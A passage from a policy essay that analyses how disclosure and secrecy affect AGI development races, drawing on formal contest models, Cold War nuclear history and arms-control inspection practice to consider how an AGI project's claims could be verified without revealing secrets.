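Each side increases its effort until one more unit adds one unit to its expected prize. For the leader this means *Vay*/(*ax* + *y*)² = 1, and for the follower it means *Vax*/(*ax* + *y*)² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if *x* = *y*, so in equilibrium each side's effort is *Va*/(1 + *a*)².

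With a prize of 100, each side spends 25 when they are equally productive (*a* = 1), 16 when one is four times as productive as the other (*a* = 4), and 9 when it is nine times as productive (*a* = 9). A follower who is far behind gains little from trying harder, so the leader can ease off too. Disclosure therefore raises effort on both sides if it reveals a near tie and lowers it if it reveals a large lead.

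The other three effects also fit the formula. Teaching a rival reduces *a*. Proof that the technology works raises *V* for anyone who had doubted it. The leader's intentions matter because *V* is the difference between winning and losing, which shrinks if the loser will share the benefits and grows if the winner is likely to threaten the loser. The examples below assume that both sides hold the same beliefs before and after the disclosure.

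| What the disclosure reveals | Change in the model | Effort by each side |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the leader's method | *a* falls from 9 to 4 | Rises from 9 to 16 |
| That the technology works, when both had given it an even chance | *V* rises from 50 to 100, with *a* = 4 | Rises from 8 to 16 |
| That the lead is larger than they thought | *a* rises from 4 to 9 | Falls from 16 to 9 |
| That the two sides are level | *a* falls from 4 to 1 | Rises from 16 to 25 |
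| That the loser will receive benefits worth 40 | *V* falls from 100 to 60, with *a* = 4 | Falls from 16 to 9.6 |
| That the winner will threaten the loser | *V* rises from 100 to 150, with *a* = 4 | Rises from 16 to 24 |

The model also shows when a leader would want to disclose. Suppose *a* is 9 but the follower believes the two are level, and so spends 25. The leader does best by spending about 14, for an expected gain of 69 after costs. If the follower knew the truth, the leader would gain 81. Now suppose the two are level but the follower believes it is far behind and spends only 9. The leader then gains 49, compared with 25 if the follower knew. A leader who cares only about winning would therefore publish a large lead and hide a small one. Rivals who understand this would take silence as a sign that the lead is small.

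### What the contest leaves out

In the contest, a side can compete only by doing its own work, but a real follower could also steal. A follower that learns it is far behind may move money from research to espionage, and the drop in total research effort would then overstate how much the news had calmed it.

Sabotage and pre-emptive attack are more serious omissions. When *a* is 9, the follower has a 10% chance of winning 100 and spends 9, so it expects to gain only 1 from racing. When the sides are level, it expects to gain 25. News of a large lead therefore makes the race hardly worth entering, which would calm a competing company. But the low expected gain also makes any alternative to racing more attractive, including an attack on the leader's data centres, so the same news could alarm a nuclear-armed state.

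The contest also has no prize for second place, but a country that builds AGI a year after its rival might still be able to defend itself, and a company might sell a slightly weaker model at a profit. Such a follower has a reason to continue after losing the race for first place, and would welcome the leader's methods.

Finally, the formula measures effort rather than danger, so more spending on safety by both sides would count as fiercer competition. Finding out whether disclosure makes a disaster more likely requires a model in which competitors can trade safety for speed.

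### Races in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of this kind. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team doesn't care who builds a safe AI, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

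The model compares three situations. Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; or everyone knows everything. For two teams, its formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Importance of capability (μ) and enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 4, enmity 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| μ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
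| μ = 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, so a dangerous winner emerges only if all the teams are weak. When teams know each other's capabilities too, even a strong leader takes risks if a rival is close behind, which is why public knowledge is so much worse than private knowledge in the top row. But in the bottom row, where capability matters little and the teams are less hostile, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. The model's results are therefore more mixed than the claim it is often cited for, that openness makes races more dangerous.

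Those results depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed this assumption for a race between two states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their model adds a "decisiveness" parameter, *m*, which controls how reliably a performance lead produces a win. A state with lead *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*md*)). When *m* is 0, each state has an even chance of winning, and as *m* grows, the model approaches the earlier one.

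In their main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. Below that level, a state that learns it is close to its rival can't gain enough by cutting corners to justify the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect research to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive near the end. For example, early estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and narrowed as the work advanced. If AI development follows the same pattern, publishing capabilities becomes riskier as a close race nears its end.

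A dominant project is by definition not in a close race. In the most decisive version of the model, with public knowledge, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of one third, while a lead of 0.9 gives the maximum, at which the leader takes every precaution. Both models therefore support telling rivals about a very large lead.

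This conclusion may not hold when the rival is hostile. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned to control its risks. It finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't do so unless it catches up with the leader. But according to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, earlier work by Stafford and colleagues found that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. A lead that reassures an allied government could therefore push an enemy to deploy before it can control the risks.

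All these models make strong assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, as do Emery-Xu and colleagues in their basic model, and both treat each side's capability as fixed. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed the loser's tests to cause harm too, the danger rose in all three situations. Disclosure in these models changes only what competitors know, so the models leave out the possibility that it teaches competitors how to become more capable.

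### Openness about methods, safety and goals

In a later paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom, a co-author of the 2013 model, considers what happens when rivals can use what they read. He argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the competitors. More of them would then be near the front, and the leader could no longer pause without risking its lead.

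The argument rests on the possibility that some safety work has to wait until an AI system is nearly complete. Bostrom's example is a control method that takes six months to design and test once the rest of the system works. A project with a nine-month lead could do this work and still be first, but not if publishing its methods had cut the lead to four months. The same problem arises if safety measures make a system slower, because a leader in a tight race can't accept the handicap.

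Bostrom judges each kind of openness separately. Sharing science and source code near the end of the race could be dangerous, but sharing them early is less risky because the ideas would have spread before the end anyway. Sharing safety techniques is "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare, but it may intensify the race and would show a government when to take over a project. Openness about goals and governance is generally welcome, because rivals who expect to benefit from the leader's success have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

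These arguments are informal, and Bostrom calls them tentative. They also give great weight to avoiding a catastrophe that would end humanity's future. Someone who cared mainly about people alive today might accept more risk to get the benefits sooner.

One event in 2026 supports the conclusion about safety information. OpenAI's disclosure of a failure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records and find an incident it had missed. There is no sign that the disclosure helped anyone build a stronger model.

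Bostrom also sees a problem with being open now and closed later. A project that can stop publishing whenever it likes has not committed to sharing anything, so its openness does little to reassure rivals about the end of the race. Cross-holdings of shares and joint research ventures are harder to abandon, and they give competitors a direct stake in the leader's success. A right to a share of the benefits could do the same for members of a joint project.

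### When states reveal a secret weapon

Armed forces face a similar choice when a weapon works only if the enemy doesn't understand it. They have to reveal the weapon for it to deter an attack, but it may stop working once they do. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) explains the dilemma through the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine to deter any attack but has not yet told anyone about it. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this quiet, fearing that the Soviets would make them harder to detect. After a spy ring revealed the secret, the Americans needed years to recover some of the ability.

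Green and Long suggest that a state deciding whether to reveal a capability should ask whether it is unique and whether the adversary could easily counter it. East German intelligence sources described CANOPY WING, an American programme of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet command systems. It was hard to replace and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so concealment made sense. By contrast, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence radio. It had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air-defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their procedures quickly. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long conclude that states are more likely to signal a capability when they might be able to duplicate it and doubt that the adversary can respond.

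By this test, an AGI project would hide a cyberattack that relies on one unfixed flaw, since a single software update would stop the attack. It could more readily reveal that its models find such flaws at a high rate, because no update would remove that ability. However, the test covers only military and political advantage, so a government following it might hide the flaw from the hospitals and banks that need to fix it.

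A state can also reveal a capability while concealing the technical data behind it, a lesson Holmes (2020) draws from US stealth aircraft in *Article Review 145*. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that the aircraft were effective while apparently feeding them false technical details. As late as 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft.

AI developers can honestly demonstrate what a model can do without revealing how they built it. The Riemann hypothesis proof showed everyone how capable an unreleased Anthropic model was, and mathematicians could check the proof without knowing how the company had trained the model. A result that outsiders can verify is much more convincing than a boast and reveals less than a technical paper. But it also shows rivals that the capability is achievable, which may encourage them to invest.

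Public displays can also mislead. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and antennae on deck, while better American ships kept their missiles out of sight. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes partial disclosure as a way to make competitors waste money on defences against something they only half understand. A dominant project, or the government behind it, might have the same incentive. Rivals would then have reason to distrust its announcements unless an independent body had checked them.

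### Flerov's inference from silence

Secrecy can reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for work on nuclear fission and, according to Linda Hall Library, found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on it for two years. He concluded that these countries must be working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging a Soviet programme. The silence may have been less complete than he thought, since Emery-Xu and colleagues write that important fission results appeared in journals as late as 1942.

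Flerov noticed the silence because physicists had previously published so much. If an AI company that had released test scores every three months suddenly stopped, competitors could reasonably suspect a breakthrough. When a project decides case by case what to disclose, rivals can read meaning into each silence. A dominant project can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which facts it will publish and when, so that the timing of its reports reveals nothing.

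### Stalin before and after Hiroshima

Stalin had far better evidence than missing papers. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* says that he authorised new nuclear research in September 1942, and that intelligence from Britain and the United States gave the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, a clear picture of American progress. But the Soviet project remained small. In September 1944, Kurchatov wrote to the secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, about the enormous effort abroad and complained that the Soviet one was still "completely unsatisfactory" (*Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*).

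Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin put Beria in charge of a committee with power over research, uranium mining and construction. In the same order, he told Beria to gather more foreign intelligence on the bomb (*Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op*, 1945, in English at the Wilson Center Digital Archive). According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Kurchatov could now have anything he asked for.

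Spies taught Soviet scientists a great deal, but that alone did not produce a crash programme. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), in an article about a history of the Soviet bomb, asks what would have happened if Stalin and Beria had heeded their own agents' warnings earlier. A leader can disbelieve or ignore a secret report, but nobody could doubt that the bomb worked after Hiroshima.

The war with Germany had also ended by that summer, so the Soviet Union had more people and materials to spare. Hiroshima showed both that the bomb worked and that the United States was willing to use it. We therefore cannot tell how much of the acceleration came from proof of the technology and how much from fear of American intentions.

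Soviet effort increased sharply after the United States built the first atomic bomb, although in the simple contest the follower should have stopped once it had lost. The Soviet Union still had reason to build a bomb because a second country with one could deter the first. A rival government might think the same way about AGI, in which case news of a dominant project's success would start that government's largest effort.

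### Sputnik and the missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Americans had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. After the launch he treated the US programme as more urgent, and it put a satellite in orbit four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case in which public news of a close race made both sides hurry.

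The missile race of the same years shows how false information can do harm. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", apparently hoping that the Americans would think themselves too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead and could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, but the United States responded by quickly building its own. By 1961, when American satellite photographs had helped to dispel the supposed "missile gap", the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

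Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the dangerous build-up might not have happened if the Soviets had credibly shared their real capabilities. This is plausible for the years before 1961, although the Soviets had only four missiles and an obvious reason to hide that. But the United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead. Accurate information corrected the American estimate, but military plans and domestic politics kept the build-up going.

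South Africa shows the advantage of secrecy. It assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without provoking a race, partly because its rivals did not know how far it had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it, but they show that concealment sometimes prevents a race and that an exaggerated lead can start one.

### The argument over training AGI in secret

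Kokotajlo's 2025 essay against training AGI in secret rests on his belief that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China will learn the important facts by spying. If so, secrecy would mainly keep information from the American public, Congress and independent scientists.

If rivals really are working at full effort, proof of a capability, a narrow gap or hostile intentions can't make them try harder. Disclosure could then speed them up only if they learned something from it. Kokotajlo expected competitors to learn little from the disclosure he proposed, because it leaves the algorithms secret.

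Stalin's behaviour supports only half of this argument. His spies obtained the secrets, but he did not race at full effort until the Americans revealed the bomb by using it. A government that learns of an AGI project through its intelligence service may also hesitate, because its agents could be wrong or the developer could be exaggerating. A public, independently checked announcement would remove that doubt. Whether Kokotajlo is right therefore depends on how close rivals already are to their spending limits. A government can partly judge this from their purchases of chips and electricity.

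Critics of the essay were more worried about competitors without spies. American companies probably don't spy on one another as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos. Other companies and open-weight developers could use a company's test scores, and accounts of how it uses its models, to identify the research that works and to raise money.

One reply is that under a rule covering every developer, the leader would give up some information but would also learn what its rivals were doing, which it wouldn't if it published alone. Another is that engineers and investors already hear much of what would be disclosed privately. The public and Congress hear it as rumour, which companies can dismiss as hype, so an official disclosure may tell them far more than it tells a competitor. Neither reply removes the risk that a careful leader loses time it would have used for safety testing.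 Disclosure helps more if information flows from reckless developers to careful ones, but a general rule can't ensure that.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's released models tied on one public scoreboard in late November 2026, which suggests that the leading companies are already close to each other. Followers with fewer resources can also learn a lot from products on sale. If the Chinese company Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, as US agencies allege, that model's answers to customers helped Moonshot more than a safety case would have.

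In a race this close, rivals already know roughly where they stand on released models, so secrecy mainly hides the gap between their unreleased ones. Formal models of AI races give some reason to keep that gap private if it is small and the race is almost over. But a government that doesn't know the gap can't tell whether the companies are cutting safety tests to keep up. Giving a regulator the exact scores and publishing only broad ranges would preserve some of the rivals' uncertainty.

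A dominant project's competitors might have given up on first place and might not be working at full effort, which would weaken Kokotajlo's assumption. News that the leader had stalled could bring them back into the race, as could publication of a method that needs little computing power. But a project with a lead of a year or more could lose a few months of it to disclosure and still have time to pause for safety work. The argument that any disclosure would make it lose the race is therefore much less convincing than it would be for Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026.

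## On-site inspection, and how inspectors work without learning secrets

A project's members and rivals can rely on its reports only if someone outside the project has checked them. In arms control, this checking follows a cycle. The inspected party declares what it has, and inspectors enter and measure something they can compare with the declaration. The inspectors then report what they found, and the parties settle any dispute.

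### Declaration and entry

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, starting from each state's own accounts. Under the rules in the IAEA's safeguards glossary, a state must provide preliminary information about a new facility as soon as it decides to build it, and more as the design and construction advance. Inspectors can therefore plan their measurements before the plant opens. Monitoring equipment would likewise be easier to fit to a data centre before its chips arrived.

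The IAEA adopted the model Additional Protocol in 1997, after inspectors discovered undeclared nuclear work in several states. The protocol lets the agency look for plants or activities that a state has left out of an otherwise accurate declaration. A state that accepts it makes a wider declaration within 180 days and updates it every May, according to *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020), a fact sheet from the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Inspectors can then ask to visit other places, usually with at least 24 hours' notice. The minimum is two hours when they want to see another part of a site during certain other visits, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). The agency may give even less notice in exceptional circumstances, as the Congressional Research Service's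 *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains.

These extra rights affect what the agency can conclude. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of them was in peaceful use, but could vouch only for the declared material in 61 others. Inspectors of an AGI project could face the same limit. They might confirm that three declared data centres did what the project said, without knowing whether the project had a fourth.

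The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, sets the timetable. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. It then has up to 36 hours to bring the team to the site, and the two sides can negotiate the site's boundary for another 72 hours. The state must let the inspectors inside the boundary they requested within 108 hours of their landing, so five days may pass between the notice and their entry.

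Until the inspectors arrive, the host must record the vehicles leaving the site. The inspectors then take over, but they may not search staff or their private cars. These rules make it hard to remove a chemical reactor unseen, but an engineer could leave with a drive in a pocket, or delete the records without leaving. An inspection of an AI project would require preserving its logs and monitoring its network connections from the moment the notice arrived.

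No state has requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), written by the treaty's inspectorate, explains that member states have instead asked for less formal missions, in Syria and elsewhere. The inspectorate still trains for challenge inspections, but in May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not designated the entry points that a team would use. The unused right may deter some cheating, though nobody can measure how much. A challenge is also an accusation, which governments may hesitate to make against an ally or a trading partner. Members of a joint AGI project would probably hesitate too, so they should rely mainly on routine visits that nobody has to justify.

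### Measuring plutonium

Nuclear inspectors look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. How often they need to look depends partly on how quickly someone could turn the material into bomb parts.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7 to 10 days |
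| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

The agency also estimates a "detection time", the time inspectors have to catch a step towards a bomb before the state completes it. If inspectors check used reactor fuel once a year, a state could remove some after one visit and have bomb parts long before the next.

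At plants that process loose material, inspectors compare how much material should be there with how much they measure. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 104 kg, the 1 kg difference could be a measurement error or a theft. Eight such losses would add up to a significant quantity, so inspectors track the total difference over time as well as looking for one large removal.

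States can cheat by falsifying records, replacing fuel with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant during a visit. An AI project could similarly move chips between sites or run a harmless program while inspectors were present. Inspectors can make borrowing harder by visiting several sites at once.

The IAEA's thresholds are disputed. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts a proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold, to roughly 1 kg and 3 kg, because a bomb can need much less than the official amounts. The agency still uses the higher figures. So a threshold can last for decades without agreement that it is right, as long as the parties agree to use it.

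### What 18 inspections can find

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. At a missile base, inspectors could choose one missile, count its warheads and compare the count with a list the two countries had already exchanged.

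A small number of random visits can be surprisingly effective. Suppose 5 of 100 sites break the rules and inspectors visit 18 different ones at random. The chance that they miss all five is

(82 × 81 × 80 × 79 × 78) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.36,

so the chance of visiting at least one is about 64%. To raise this to 95%, they would need 45 visits a year. If the same five sites kept breaking the rules, 18 fresh random visits each year would reach the same 95% after three years.

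But inspectors may visit a site and miss the violation. If they have an even chance of recognising one, their chance of catching anyone in the first year falls from 64% to 38%. Random sampling is good at finding widespread cheating, but if only one secret site breaks the rules, inspectors have just an 18% chance of visiting it.

A dominant project might have only a handful of data centres, so inspectors would visit them all and sample chips within each. If a secret training run used 10% of the chips in a building, checking 30 chips at random would give a 96% chance of finding at least one used in the run. This assumes that the chips' records are genuine and that inspectors can interpret them. Spreading visits over three years, as in the other example, would be useless here because the training run could be over in weeks.

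### Reports, disputes and the end of New START

Someone has to decide what a suspicious finding means. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA gives the state a chance to answer its questions and tells the state its conclusions. A serious dispute over chemical weapons can go to the UN Security Council or General Assembly. But UNIDIR (2023) finds that the inspectorate has resolved a range of failures through steps like informal clarification and technical assistance. New START had a joint commission that was supposed to meet at least twice a year.

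None of these procedures work if a party refuses to take part. The United States and Russia agreed to suspend New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*). The United States tried to restart them in 2022 and Russia refused, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia then stopped exchanging data and notifications, and the United States responded with countermeasures (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, after almost six of its fifteen years without inspections.

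The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* notes that the negotiators had settled details as small as the inspectors' right to bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape". But a detailed procedure could not make Russia admit inspectors. Members of an AGI project could agree in advance on a consequence for refusing inspection. For example, the project's permission to train larger models could lapse automatically if inspectors had not completed a visit in the past 60 days. The members would then not have to agree on a punishment during a dispute, although they would still need a way to enforce it, such as control over chip supplies.

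Parties can also disagree about how much inspection is enough. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake, and no measurement could show that three inspections were too few and seven enough. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

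### Why inspection can make an agreement impossible

The Soviet Union had reason to worry about foreigners travelling around its territory. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this kind of worry is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Monitoring has to be good enough to catch cheating, but it may also reveal weaknesses that help the other side attack or win an arms race. If monitoring good enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much, no agreement can satisfy both sides.

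They develop the argument with a model of one state that could secretly arm and another that monitors it. If we ignore the small discount for waiting one period, the first state will keep its promise when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds before the next check, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides together save by having an agreement, which is the most the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is what the cheater gains from success, and *k* is what the attempt costs. The left-hand side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to gain.

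Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of succeeding before the next check, the monitor needs to detect at least 33% of unfinished efforts. If faster technology doubles that chance to 20% and nothing else changes, the monitor needs to detect about 88%.

Monitoring also has an upper limit. As inspectors see more, the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict improve, and at some point it would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the minimum level of monitoring needed is below this maximum. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections did not give the monitoring state this advantage, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could let inspectors see everything.

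They describe three outcomes, which depend on what the monitor can see alone and what its inspectors would learn by accident.

| Situation | Expected result | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
| States can see enough from outside | Agreement without inspections | Limits on large warships in the 1920s and 1930s |
| They need inspections, which expose few other secrets | Agreement with inspections | The 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles |
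| They need inspections, which expose many other secrets | No agreement | Limits on armies and air forces between the world wars |

Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could count them. But only inspectors could have checked aircraft factories, which could switch quickly from civilian to military production. Britain refused such inspections partly because they would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard", meaning how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

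The missile treaty shows that negotiators can alter the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive plants. The two sides settled for a narrower system, which included permanent monitors at a missile factory. A sensor there could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

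Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, most often at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the organisation that guarded him. He had reason to fear that inspections would help the United States overthrow him, because American intelligence had penetrated earlier UN teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

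Coe and Vaynman chose their cases to cover different periods and weapons, and the documents show officials openly weighing the trade-off. Other scholars give more weight to domestic politics or the desire for military superiority. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

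### When the argument applies to an AGI project

The trade-off is severe when outsiders can't see enough without entering, the activity they want to check is hard to tell from permitted work, and the site contains other secrets.

An AGI project only partly meets the first condition, because outsiders can find a large data centre and estimate its size but cannot tell what it is computing. The second and third conditions apply more strongly. Daley points out that one cluster may serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed below a limit might ask how the engineers had connected the chips and how heavily they used them. A rival could use the same answers to learn where the bottlenecks were and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power.

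The danger depends on who sends the inspectors. A hostile government could use a floor plan for sabotage. A domestic regulator has no such motive, but it could leak the plan or use what it learned to take control of the company. Foreign members of a joint project fall in between, because they have a stake in its success but may also have AI companies of their own. Coe and Vaynman's argument is therefore stronger against inspection by rivals than by members or a regulator.

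Daley doubts that a leader that expected a lasting monopoly would accept monitoring at all. In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals could still get the leader to agree by offering something in return, because both sides would be better off without a race or a war. Rivals would have to offer something nearly as valuable to the leader as winning, and make promises it believes. A project that expects to overtake every government may not believe any such offer.

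An AI system can pick out a suspicious training run from records that would overwhelm a human team, but it can also combine individually harmless records to work out secrets. In Daley's example, a series of brief compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The inspected side also has to consider what future systems could infer from stored data. If it responds by sharing less, the inspectors become less certain and ask for more. Daley proposes "filterability", which means designing the monitoring to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and letting the inspected side check what the inspectors collected and kept. Nobody has shown that this works against a determined state.

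Another remedy is to send inspectors who work for neither side. The chemical weapons treaty bars nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from a challenge inspection team, although the accuser may send an observer. Neutral inspectors help only if both sides trust the inspectorate to report cheating and keep out spies.

### Managed access

The treaty also lets the host conceal things during an inspection. The host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether a banned substance is present, so that inspectors don't learn a company's recipe. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all, or admit only one inspector to an especially sensitive area.

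In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that what it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors should begin with the least intrusive method they find acceptable and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

Suppose inspectors at a data centre want to know whether a locked hall contains undeclared AI chips. The project says the hall holds ordinary storage for a military customer. The inspectors could measure how much power enters the hall and how much heat leaves it. If the figures were far too low for AI chips, the inspectors would not need to go in. If the figures were high, they could pick 20 of the 400 cabinets at random and ask the project to open them with the labels covered. The inspectors would learn whether those cabinets contained AI chips, but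 not whose work the machines did.

New START relied on a similar compromise. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* explains that the host could cover the warheads on a missile but had to cover each one separately. Inspectors could count the covered warheads without seeing what they looked like. This worked because the treaty limited the number of warheads, not their design. Covers are much less useful when inspectors need to find out what a computer program does.

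### Information barriers

Sometimes inspectors need a measurement that would reveal a secret. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the IAEA to be able to confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from dismantled weapons, so that neither country could quietly put it back into bombs. But the exact mass and composition of a weapon component are secret, even from IAEA inspectors.

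The solution was an information barrier. A detector outside the container measured gamma rays, which identify the types of plutonium, and neutrons, which help to determine the mass. A computer inside a shielded casing applied three agreed tests to the results: whether plutonium was present, whether the mix of types was suitable for weapons, and whether the mass exceeded a fixed minimum. Inspectors saw only lights for pass or fail. The equipment had no outside connection, and a security circuit cut the power if someone opened the casing.

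The parties had to fix the minimum mass in advance, because repeated yes-or-no answers can reveal a number. If inspectors knew that the mass was between 0 and 8 kg and could choose a new threshold each time, ten answers would narrow it to a range of about 8 grams. Similarly, learning whether an AI model scored at least 50% on a hacking test reveals little, but a series of answers at different thresholds would reveal its score.

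The host also needed to be sure that the box did not record secrets, and the inspectors needed to be sure that the host had not rigged it to show a green light. Whichever side handled the box last had the better opportunity to tamper with it. One solution is to build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. The inspectors would dismantle a box that had never measured the secret object, and the host would keep the one that had.

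Scientists from the three parties built and demonstrated prototypes, and Russian engineers showed American colleagues another working system in 2009. But the two governments never signed the agreement that would have put the method into use. By the time the initiative ended in 2002, a model agreement was ready, but leadership had changed in both countries, interest had faded, and the governments had not settled how much material to submit or how binding the commitment would be. The prototypes show that the idea is technically sound, but it was never tested by years of use between governments that distrusted each other.

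### Clean rooms, enclaves and cryptographic proofs

Digital versions of these methods protect secrets in different ways. Gomez and colleagues list several options for auditors of AI companies, including clean rooms, tiered access, and limits on time and rate of use. A clean room lets inspectors read secret material on the host's computers but not take copies away. In a monitored session, inspectors use a live system while software records each command and may limit how much information they can extract.

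Clean rooms have long been used to inspect real products. From 2010, a centre in Banbury, England, examined the source code of telecommunications equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei paid for the centre, but the centre's staff held British security clearances. In 2018 and 2019 the centre's oversight board could offer only limited assurance, partly because the centre struggled to confirm that the code it had read matched the code running in the equipment.

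An AGI project could reduce that problem with a cryptographic fingerprint of its model weights. Anyone who has the weights can recompute this short number, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. If the model inspectors test has the same fingerprint as the one doing the project's research, the inspectors know the weights are identical. They still need proof that the project honestly reported the research model's fingerprint.

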